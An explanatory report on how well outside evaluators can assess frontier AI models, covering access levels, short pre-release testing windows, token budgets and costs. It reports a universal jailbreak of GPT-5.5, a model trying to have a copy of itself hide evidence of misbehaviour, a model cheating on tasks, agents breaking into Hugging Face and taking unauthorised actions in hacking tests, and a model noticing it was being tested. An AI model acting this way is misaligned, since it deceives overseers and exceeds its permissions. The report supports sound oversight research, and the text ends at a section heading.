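# Can Outside Evaluators Keep Up With Frontier AI Labs?

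## What do AI labs know about their models that outsiders do not?

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Before releasing a model, a lab normally tests whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it might work against the people in charge of it. The lab publishes the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model. Because the lab profits from the release, governments and others have wanted outside evaluators to check the model too. These evaluators are government bodies, nonprofits and companies that test or review a lab's models without belonging to the lab.

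An outside evaluator starts out knowing much less about a model than the lab that built it. The lab's staff chose the training data, watched the model during training, and may have used it at work before anyone else saw it. The evaluator typically gets access to the model and some documents, and has to finish by a deadline.

### The evaluators

Two of the main evaluators are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) started work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a small office in the Commerce Department that tests models under voluntary agreements with the labs. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and labs often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none (Edwards, *CAISI Signs Frontier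 AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, 2026). In autumn 2026 the office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

METR, a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer on their own. It takes no money from AI companies, but it does use a lot of free tokens from them (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Apollo Research specialises in deception and sabotage by models, and its *Scheming research* lists an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from July 2026. SecureBio, another nonprofit, covers biology. The questions in its Virology Capabilities Test are about how to fix laboratory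 procedures that have gone wrong. Expert virologists with internet access average only 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

### What a pre-release evaluation involves

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes four kinds of test. Automated tests, which take the fewest resources, are sets of questions that software grades. In agent tests, evaluators give the model tools and a job with many steps, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer. In red teaming, an expert tries to get harmful help from the model by whatever route looks promising. Studies with human subjects are the slowest, and compare how well people do a task using the model with how well they do it using ordinary tools such as internet search. UK AISI planned to begin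 with the automated tests and go on to the more demanding ones if the first results looked worrying.

A low score on any of these can mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the tester asked badly. A large part of the work is therefore elicitation, or getting the model to show the most it can do. Evaluators rewrite prompts, train the model further on the task (fine-tuning), build software tools around it and try to get past its safeguards. This is why UK AISI wanted labs to supply a "helpful-only" version, one without the training to refuse harmful requests. Even with these methods, UK AISI thought the science was not developed enough for an evaluation to certify that a model is safe.

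The lab then decides whether to fix the fault, report the finding in the system card, delay the release, or proceed anyway. In April 2026, UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a general method, known as a universal jailbreak, for getting past the safeguards on the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but UK AISI could not properly test the final version to confirm this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to UK AISI.

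Labs usually have a say over publication too. Outside evaluations mostly happen when a company opts in or pays for one, which is why companies control the terms, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require assessors to get written approval before they publish. After evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) wrote that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

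### What the gap consists of

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what a lab can give an evaluator into model access, model information and evaluation time. Evaluators also need computing power and the skill to interpret results, which depend heavily on their own resources.

AI labs know more than outsiders about their models' training data and internal test results. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says the training data includes public internet material, material from partners, and material from users and human trainers, and it mentions filters for harmful content. Nobody could work out from this how much virology the model was trained on. Internal test results can be just as hard to see. In one case that Charnock and colleagues describe, OpenAI gave METR only an attestation that METR's findings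 did not contradict the company's own. That offered some reassurance, but METR could not check the attestation against OpenAI's results.

Labs also normally learn of incidents before outsiders do. OpenAI told METR that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR reasonably counted the disclosure in OpenAI's favour, but the case also shows how much an evaluator depends on what the lab tells it. In the summer of 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California has since sued OpenAI, and in the lawsuit the state's attorney general alleges that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Someone without the company's records could hardly have compiled that count. When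 a lab uses models only internally, regulators cannot even find out independently that they exist, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains.

Evaluators can have different degrees of access to the model itself. Black-box access lets an evaluator only send inputs and read outputs. The outputs may include the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, and the lab may also provide checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and usually allows some fine-tuning. White-box access lets the evaluator examine and alter the internals, including the activations, which are the numbers a model computes while it produces an answer. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels by combining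 these degrees with increasing amounts of information. They thought labs could easily provide the middle level. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

Outside researchers had little access in one serious case, the Hugging Face break-in. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three of them had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. The paper also cites an auditing game in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and set teams to find it. A team with the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed.

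Researchers disagree about whether an evaluator can make up for poor access with other resources. Charnock and colleagues think it mostly can't, because some flaws are very hard to find from outputs alone, no matter how much documentation the evaluator has. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks as stand-in auditors and varied their access, number of queries and size. For measuring bias between two groups, more queries and bigger auditors mattered more than access. For catching a developer who passes off false outputs as the model's real ones, access was decisive. Lie detection fell in between, since access to one hidden layer of the model helped a great deal but access to more layers added little. The models tested were small classifiers and four open-weight language models, none of them near the frontier. The importance of access probably depends on the task for frontier models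 too, but the exact trade-offs are probably different.

Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days or more as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators who get only a short time with a model before its release rarely have time to design a new test or rerun one that failed.

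A lack of computing power can prevent outsiders from running an experiment at all. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by fine-tuning it. OpenAI ran the experiments itself and asked outsiders to review the methods because, it said, few organisations beyond the major labs have the infrastructure to repeat the experiments. The reviewers got the procedure changed, but they could not redo the work themselves.

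The least obvious part of the gap is that outsiders can struggle to interpret their own test results. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes 50% of the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider any of its figures a robust measurement, so it relied partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

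### Two kinds of parity, and a weaker aim

Some people who want to close the gap want parity of access, meaning that outside evaluators can see and use what the lab's own evaluators can. Others want parity of capacity, which requires much more, because a government must be able to assess a model as well as the lab can with its own staff, methods and computing.

Outside evaluators can lack access, skill, or both. UK AISI had the skill to break GPT-5.5's safeguards but lacked the access to confirm the repair. The Hugging Face investigators were short of both. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that, besides the limits on what they could see, the incident was so large that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. More documents would not have solved this second problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues more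 generally that disclosure can in principle remove secrecy but cannot by itself help an overseer whose abilities have fallen behind the system.

Evaluators can instead aim to know only enough to check a particular claim. The nonprofit METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) judged, among other things, whether Anthropic had provided adequate information to support the claims in one section of a risk report. The section relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a survey of how staff used the models. METR needed to see evidence on those points, but it did not need to be able to build or fully test the model, much as a financial auditor can check a bank's accounts without being able to run the bank.

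Claims can also be checked more or less thoroughly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels, ranging from one where auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust to one where they could rule out any serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the top two levels are not yet feasible. Checking claims is also limited because someone has to state them first. If the lab writes the list, a danger that it has overlooked or left out may never come up. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company and set their own criteria.

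### Early history, 2022 to 2024

Serious outside testing of frontier models began with GPT-4. In 2022 and early 2023, before the model's release, OpenAI gave early versions to ARC Evals, which later became METR. The group did not have the final model and could not fine-tune it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the group's statement at the time that a reliable judgment would require both the final model and the ability to fine-tune it. By 2024 METR was describing its early work with labs as informal pilots and stressing that it had not audited anyone.

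In 2024, outside evaluators had uneven access to AI models, and each lab decided how much to give. Critics complained that the labs hardly used outside evaluators, which was partly right but slightly overstated. OpenAI brought in METR and Apollo Research to test GPT-4o only after releasing the text version, according to the *GPT-4o system card*. Google, however, had let outside groups test an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks and turn down its safety filters.

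Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (November 2024) argued that demand for good safety tests ("evals") could grow faster than the supply. A more capable model can do more things, so there is more to test. The tests also get harder to build. A set of questions was enough to test a chatbot, but testing an agent requires a realistic task with working software around it. Building one good suite could occupy a small research team for months, and running the tests might be only a tenth of the total effort. Apollo cited SWE-bench as an example of a flawed test. Developers used its 2,294 programming problems to compare models until it turned out that many of the problems were underspecified or impossible to solve.

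So the gap can widen even as outsiders improve. Suppose, with invented figures, that evaluators can test for 40 of the 100 dangerous things a model might do, and two years later for 120 of 600. They can test for three times as many, but their coverage has fallen from 40% to 20%. Something similar has happened with access. METR had far more access to GPT-5.6 Sol than ARC Evals had to GPT-4. It had the final model, a version without guardrails and the raw chain of thought, but it still could not produce a firm measurement.

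Apollo believed in 2024 that more money, people and time would close the gap. It also expected labs and governments to make decisions with whatever tests existed at the time rather than wait for better ones.

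## How much time do outside evaluators get before a release?

Outside evaluators usually get about a week with a model before its release. The documented cases range from three working days to four weeks, and in September 2026 UK AISI got no time with one of Anthropic's most capable models. Labs follow no common rule on how long evaluators get, and they often don't publish the length.

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the durations that appear in system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for that list and miclchen spot-checked it, so the entries are worth comparing with the originals. Several of the important ones hold up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 confirms UK AISI's three working days. METR wrote that it received GPT-4.5 a week before release. Its GPT-5 report, which Longterm Wiki's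 *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* reproduces, mentions access four weeks ahead.

Since June 2026, few publications have given the length of an outside evaluation. METR listed what OpenAI gave it to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, but not how long it had. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 but doesn't give its length either. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that UK AISI did not test that model but did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* later covered the rest of the autumn.

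| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | METR |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | miclchen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Four weeks of access, three weeks of work | Longterm Wiki |
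| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Anthropic |
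| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June 2026 (preview) | METR | Length unpublished | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | UK AISI | None | IT Pro |
| GPT-6 Astra, by early September 2026 | UK AISI | Length unpublished | IT Pro |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | METR | Length unpublished | METR |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 22 September 2026 | UK AISI | Reportedly none | Kelly |
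| Gemini 4 Argon, autumn 2026 | UK AISI | Testing under way on 12 October, length unpublished | The Indian Express |

Some of these figures count the time an evaluator had access to a model, and others count the time it spent testing. METR had access to GPT-5 from 10 July 2025, 28 days before the release, but its evaluation took three weeks. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch and, according to miclchen, has indicated that its actual testing time was shorter. For o3, OpenAI counted 15 days and METR counted three weeks, which is the same length of time if OpenAI meant working days.

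Evaluators don't always get the finished model either. METR spent its seven days on an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, though AISI later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final version. The time left after testing also matters. SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 on 9 April 2026, two weeks before the date on OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). METR stopped work on o1-preview three days before its launch, so OpenAI would have had very little time to act on a worrying result.

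### Are the windows shrinking?

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* summarises an earlier Financial Times report that OpenAI's testers had a few days for evaluations that once took weeks or months. It puts testing time at more than six months for GPT-4 and less than a week for o3.

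That contrast probably exaggerates the fall. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before the launch, but nobody has published how long each of them had the model. They were also individuals who probed the model and gave feedback, which is a different job from running a suite of tests to a deadline. METR had about three weeks with o3, so the Financial Times' sources can't have been describing every tester's experience.

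Following one evaluator at one lab is a fairer test. METR had six days with OpenAI's models in September 2024, seven days in February 2025, about three weeks for both o3 and GPT-5, and two weeks in November 2025. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models looks more like a decline. It had less than a week, then eight days, then three working days, then no time at all with Mythos 5.1. But that is only four cases, and the last had more to do with who could see the model than with how fast Anthropic was working. CAISI had a week each with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

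The public record shows that windows are short but not that they have steadily shrunk, though it has large gaps. METR lists twelve reports on evaluations it did in partnership with labs, and miclchen found durations for six of them. The list has no reports between 19 November 2025 and 26 June 2026, a period in which Anthropic released at least three models and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. If METR's windows shrank during those months, outsiders couldn't tell. The testers who spoke to Axios may well be right about cases that never became public.

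Sharing access to a model can also reduce how much testing evaluators can do in the time they have. Axios reported that researchers often share a single endpoint, the connection through which their software sends requests to the model, and that the lab limits how many requests the endpoint will accept. If four groups split that limit equally, each can send only as many requests in seven days as it could send alone in less than two.

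Newer models also need longer tests. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Ten months later, even METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about five times as long, though that estimate is far from firm. Longer tasks generally take longer to run, and someone has to check what the model did. An evaluator with the same seven days can therefore do less with a newer model.

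### Twenty business days and the release calendar

The EU code's benchmark of 20 business days also appears in AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations. AEF-1 words it more cautiously, calling that much time "often necessary" for substantially novel systems.

Of the access windows in the table with a published length, only METR's for GPT-5 reached the EU figure of 20 working days, and METR spent less time than that working on the model. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 included six weekdays. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of the EU figure.

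Anthropic could have given evaluators the full 20 business days before releasing Opus 4.6, though doing so would have been demanding. It released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days later. Twenty business days is about 28 calendar days, or 38% of that interval. To keep its launch date, Anthropic would have needed to hand over a nearly finished model by 8 January. Apollo got its first checkpoint on 24 January.

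By the summer, there was less time between releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May, the one for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June and the one for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. A 28-day evaluation of Opus 5.5 would have had to start on 25 August to finish by its release, a week before Mythos 5.1 came out.

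Anthropic made at least seven releases between 5 February and 22 September 2026, or one every 38 days on average, including Opus 4.6 in February and Fable 5, which was out by June. OpenAI kept almost exactly the same pace from April, with GPT-5.5, the GPT-5.6 preview, the more capable GPT-5.6 models on 6 August, GPT-6 Astra, and then GPT-6 Sol and Luna together. That pace amounts to nine or ten releases a year from each lab, and the true counts may be higher. An evaluator that spent 28 days on every release from just these two labs would need 56 days of testing for every 38 calendar days, so it would usually have to run two evaluations at once.

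Not every release needs a full evaluation. Anthropic judged that neither Opus 4.8 nor Sonnet 5 advanced its capability frontier, and an outside evaluator could reasonably do a lighter check on models like these. But the evaluator would then be relying on the lab's judgement about which models matter. The frontier also moves quickly. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* ranks that model second of the 148 models tracked at its release, and 61st of the 240 tracked now.

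### What evaluators can't do in a week

A week is enough for some useful work. CAISI ran hundreds of hacking challenges in its one week with Opus 4.6 and found previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. UK AISI used its three working days to check whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. It found no sabotage. The model refused 26% of safety research tasks, compared with about 60% for two earlier Claude models. UK AISI noted that it had tried a limited number of scenarios and had not tested any other route to harm.

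Both institutes could move fast because they had tests ready. Apollo Research's existing tests were not enough for the same model, Opus 4.6. In preliminary work Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test, which made its good behaviour weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. Apollo decided that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In the summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, Apollo told readers not to treat its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic launched the model within two weeks of Apollo's first look at it.

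More time might not have fixed that evaluation. Apollo did not say how many days it would have needed, and designing a test that a capable model can't recognise is a hard research problem. But with less than two weeks until launch, Apollo couldn't really try. Short windows push evaluators towards dangers they can already test for, and those may not include a new model's most worrying behaviour.

Hurried testing can also underestimate a model. After its six days with o1-preview, METR could not confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do, which is what someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know. A small amount of work on the software around the model had substantially raised its performance, and many of its remaining failures looked fixable, so METR's score was only a minimum.

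When an evaluator finds a serious fault and the lab fixes it, somebody has to test the fixed version, and by then the release is close. UK AISI never managed to retest GPT-5.5's repaired safeguards. OpenAI responded, according to Transformer, that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. That is evidence, but it came from a process that OpenAI ran. A longer window would not have guaranteed a successful retest, but OpenAI released the model without one when it could have delayed the release until UK AISI managed it.

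Lab staff are short of time too. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations "under time pressure", and acknowledged that a misaligned model could exploit this arrangement. It also skipped three of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public hacking benchmark, partly for lack of time. Still, Anthropic had tested several snapshots of the model during training, so by its deadline it had far more than three days of results.

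### Why labs give so little notice

Labs don't often explain how much time they give outside evaluators. Anthropic did call the arrangements for Sonnet 4.5 "fairly short notice". In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic said compressed development timelines put pressure on its own evaluations, and the same pressure presumably affects outside evaluators.

Part of the reason is that a lab may keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so an evaluator who starts earlier works on a less finished version. Labs can reduce this problem by sending updates. OpenAI's red teamers for GPT-4o had access to a series of snapshots starting in early March 2024, more than two months before the launch. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that the most capable models can do harm before release, which is why some evaluators want to begin during training.

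The evaluators' weak bargaining position probably matters more. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to keep the companies' goodwill. Chan thought this led to both short testing windows and limited access. A lab that allows an extra month of testing could lose a month of sales and perhaps its lead over a rival, and an evaluator who insists on the extra month may not get access to the next model.

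### How the US government changed the windows in 2026

In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the general public yet. Officials were worried about its hacking abilities, and Hashim noted in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that the delay was partly meant to give the government time to finish its framework for testing models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) confirmed that the company was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request.

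The delay seems to have led to more testing. OpenAI later described the time before general availability as its "most extensive evaluation period yet" and wrote that it had worked with expert organisations during the preview. It did not say how many days any outside evaluator had. METR published its report on 26 June, the day the preview began, so its findings could not draw on the extra weeks. This is the best evidence from 2026 that delaying a release can lengthen evaluation, but it comes mostly from OpenAI's own description.

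UK AISI, by contrast, got no access to Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic launched it on 1 September. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, although similar American organisations did get the model. Anthropic gave no public reason. A few weeks earlier, UK AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during its hacking tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations in response. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes both events but does not establish a link between them. Ticong also points out that the institute could still find problems in a later review, but Anthropic could no longer fix them before launch.

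Three weeks later the restriction spread, and the time an evaluator got came to depend on its nationality. According to Kelly, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their 22 September models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them, while METR, which is American, published an evaluation of Opus 5.5 on the day of its release.

The Trump administration then changed its mind, as The Straits Times reported on 12 October in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The same day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. He was confident that this would continue, but told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (interview carried by NDTV Profit in *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing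 Trump Policy*).

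## How much computing does a thorough evaluation need?

A thorough evaluation of one frontier model's hacking skills can take up to 25 billion tokens. That costs about $5,000 to $125,000, depending on the model's prices and how many attempts finish early. Government institutes can usually afford this, but many university groups can't. A shortage of time is harder to fix, because the longest single tests now run for days and extra machines don't make them finish sooner.

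### Why a score depends on the token budget

An AI agent works through a task in steps, using tokens each time it runs a command, reads the result, and thinks about what to try next. Researchers call the computing a model uses while it works test-time compute. Evaluators cap the total number of tokens, mostly to control costs, and mark the task as failed if the agent hits the cap. So a failure can mean that the model couldn't do the task or that it just ran out of tokens.

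Until late 2025, the token cap rarely changed the result, since most models got stuck early and extra tokens didn't help. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the budgets evaluators typically allowed. On UK AISI's hacking tasks, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens would help about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but it would take 25 times as many extra tokens.

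A score is therefore hard to interpret without its budget. *CT0* (2026) says that a result on Cybench, the public hacking benchmark, measures the budget as much as the model if nobody states the budget. METR (2026) listed the logarithmic pattern as only one of two common patterns, and added that there may be no consistent relationship at all.

### UK AISI's study of larger budgets

UK AISI followed up in the summer of 2026 with a study that covered more than hacking. It published a summary, *More compute, more capability*, and a technical paper by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*.

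The main experiment covered three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). All six used the same simple agent software on five public benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at every task, five with feedback on whether each answer was right and five without. The researchers raised the token caps to between 5 million and 30 million per attempt. They also let the model summarise its earlier work when its memory filled up and submit up to 999 answers per attempt.

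The extra tokens made a large difference on two of the five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Subject | Largest usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
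| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath gain comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models. The small gains on software are consistent with the summary's report that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%, because published software evaluations often already allow 7 million to 16 million tokens. An evaluator who already allows that many would gain little from allowing more. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and UK AISI suspects that more computing does little when a model can't check its own work.

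Hacking is different, because a model can test whether an exploit works and try again if it doesn't. McFadyen and colleagues drew on earlier UK AISI results from 71 short hacking tasks, where all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some of those took up to 50 million. The latest models scored higher still with more than 100 million.

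The budget also changes the estimated time horizon. UK AISI estimated the horizon for its hacking tasks at an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than METR's 50%. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimate at the frontier from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

For models released over the previous year, the estimated pace of progress was also about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Someone who saw only the 2.5-million-token tests would have underestimated both the models' abilities and how fast they were improving.

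McFadyen and colleagues consider their results a conservative lower bound because they used the same simple agent software throughout, and a lab could build software better suited to each task. Some of the gains depend on telling the model when it has the right answer. That is fair for hacking, where an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, but less so for open-ended expert questions.

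### How fast the token requirement is growing

Budgets that are big enough today probably won't stay big enough, because models keep taking on longer tasks. To see how tokens relate to task length, UK AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks and found the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each one. The relationship was roughly a power law:

tokens needed = constant × (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

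A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times the tokens if a is 1.0, and about five times as many if a is 0.7.

UK AISI had earlier estimated that the frontier time horizon on its hacking tasks doubles every 4.7 months, or grows about 5.9-fold a year (2^(12/4.7)). If the tokens a task needs scale with its length raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, then the tokens needed for the hardest task that the best model can solve would grow by a factor of about 3.5 (5.9^0.7) to 6 a year.

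That estimate could be too high or too low. UK AISI measured the 4.7-month doubling with a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens, so models were managing longer tasks without using more tokens. If they keep getting more efficient, the computing requirement will grow more slowly than estimated. But horizons rise faster when the budget is larger. If the trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double about every 2.9 months and the requirement would grow by a factor of roughly 7 to 17 each year.

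UK AISI's rough figures don't match its power law. The footnote that gives the exponent also says an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. From a minute to an hour, human time rises 60-fold and tokens about 1,000-fold, which implies an exponent of about 1.7. From an hour to a 40-hour week, the exponent is about 1.9. Even if "thousands" means 9,000 and "millions" means exactly 1 million, the exponent for the first step is about 1.15. If a one-minute task took 5,000 tokens and the exponent were 1.0, a week's work would take only 12 million tokens, rather than billions.

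The technical paper by McFadyen and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because its main text contains no power law relating tokens to human time. UK AISI lists that result as forthcoming work. Perhaps the fitted exponent describes the successful attempts that used the fewest tokens, while the round figures describe more typical ones.

Other evidence is mixed on how fast token use grows with task length. *Think Fast* (2026) found that on reasoning questions, a tenfold longer time horizon came with about 15 times the tokens, an exponent of roughly 1.2. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, needed at least 30 million tokens, which is close to proportional if an hour's work takes 1.5 million tokens. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that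 would have taken an engineer weeks, which is nearer the steeper curve. The growth estimate of 3.5 to 6 times a year is best treated as cautious for very long tasks.

Human time is also a poor guide to how much computing a particular task will need. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared experts' difficulty ratings with agents' token use on coding problems and found a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour, so an evaluator can't safely give short tasks a small token budget.

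### What a full evaluation costs

Suppose an evaluator has 100 tasks, makes five attempts at each, and allows 50 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt uses its full budget, the total is 25 billion tokens. At $5 per million tokens, that costs $125,000. If the lab's endpoint accepts 10 million tokens a minute, the evaluation takes 2,500 minutes, or about 42 hours.

Real evaluations have reached this size. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, describes a full evaluation of 107 tasks with five runs each and a budget of 50 million tokens per run, or almost 27 billion tokens in total. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave each of four agent systems five sessions per problem, with a target of 100 million tokens per session. Its computing budget covered only fourteen problems, which still add up to 28 billion tokens.

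The $125,000 estimate is probably too high. Many attempts finish early, and much of the token total is text the agent has already read, which labs usually charge less for. Runs in UK AISI's March study cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. In December 2026, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, at a cost of $168, in its median run to break into Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest simulated company network. That is about $2.30 per million tokens.

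| Assumption | Cost of 500 attempts |
|---|---|
| 50 million tokens each at $5 per million | $125,000 |
| 50 million tokens each at $2.30 per million, as on Zero Energy | $57,500 |
| $10 each, UK AISI's average in the March 2026 study | $5,000 |

Five attempts per task may not be enough, though. A model that solves a task one time in ten will fail all five attempts 59% of the time, and if the ability is dangerous, even one success may matter. An evaluator would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. At the highest price in the table, 29 attempts at each of the 100 tasks would cost $725,000.

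Evaluators therefore have to choose between more attempts and longer ones. On The Last Ones, UK AISI ran three older models 15 times with up to 10 million tokens but only five times with up to 100 million.

*SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a test of long software security tasks, found that failed runs used more tokens and time than successful ones. With Anthropic's Claude Code, failed runs averaged over 80 minutes and successful ones less than 40. The hardest tests, which a model mostly fails, are therefore likely to need the most computing.

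### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and the price of repeats

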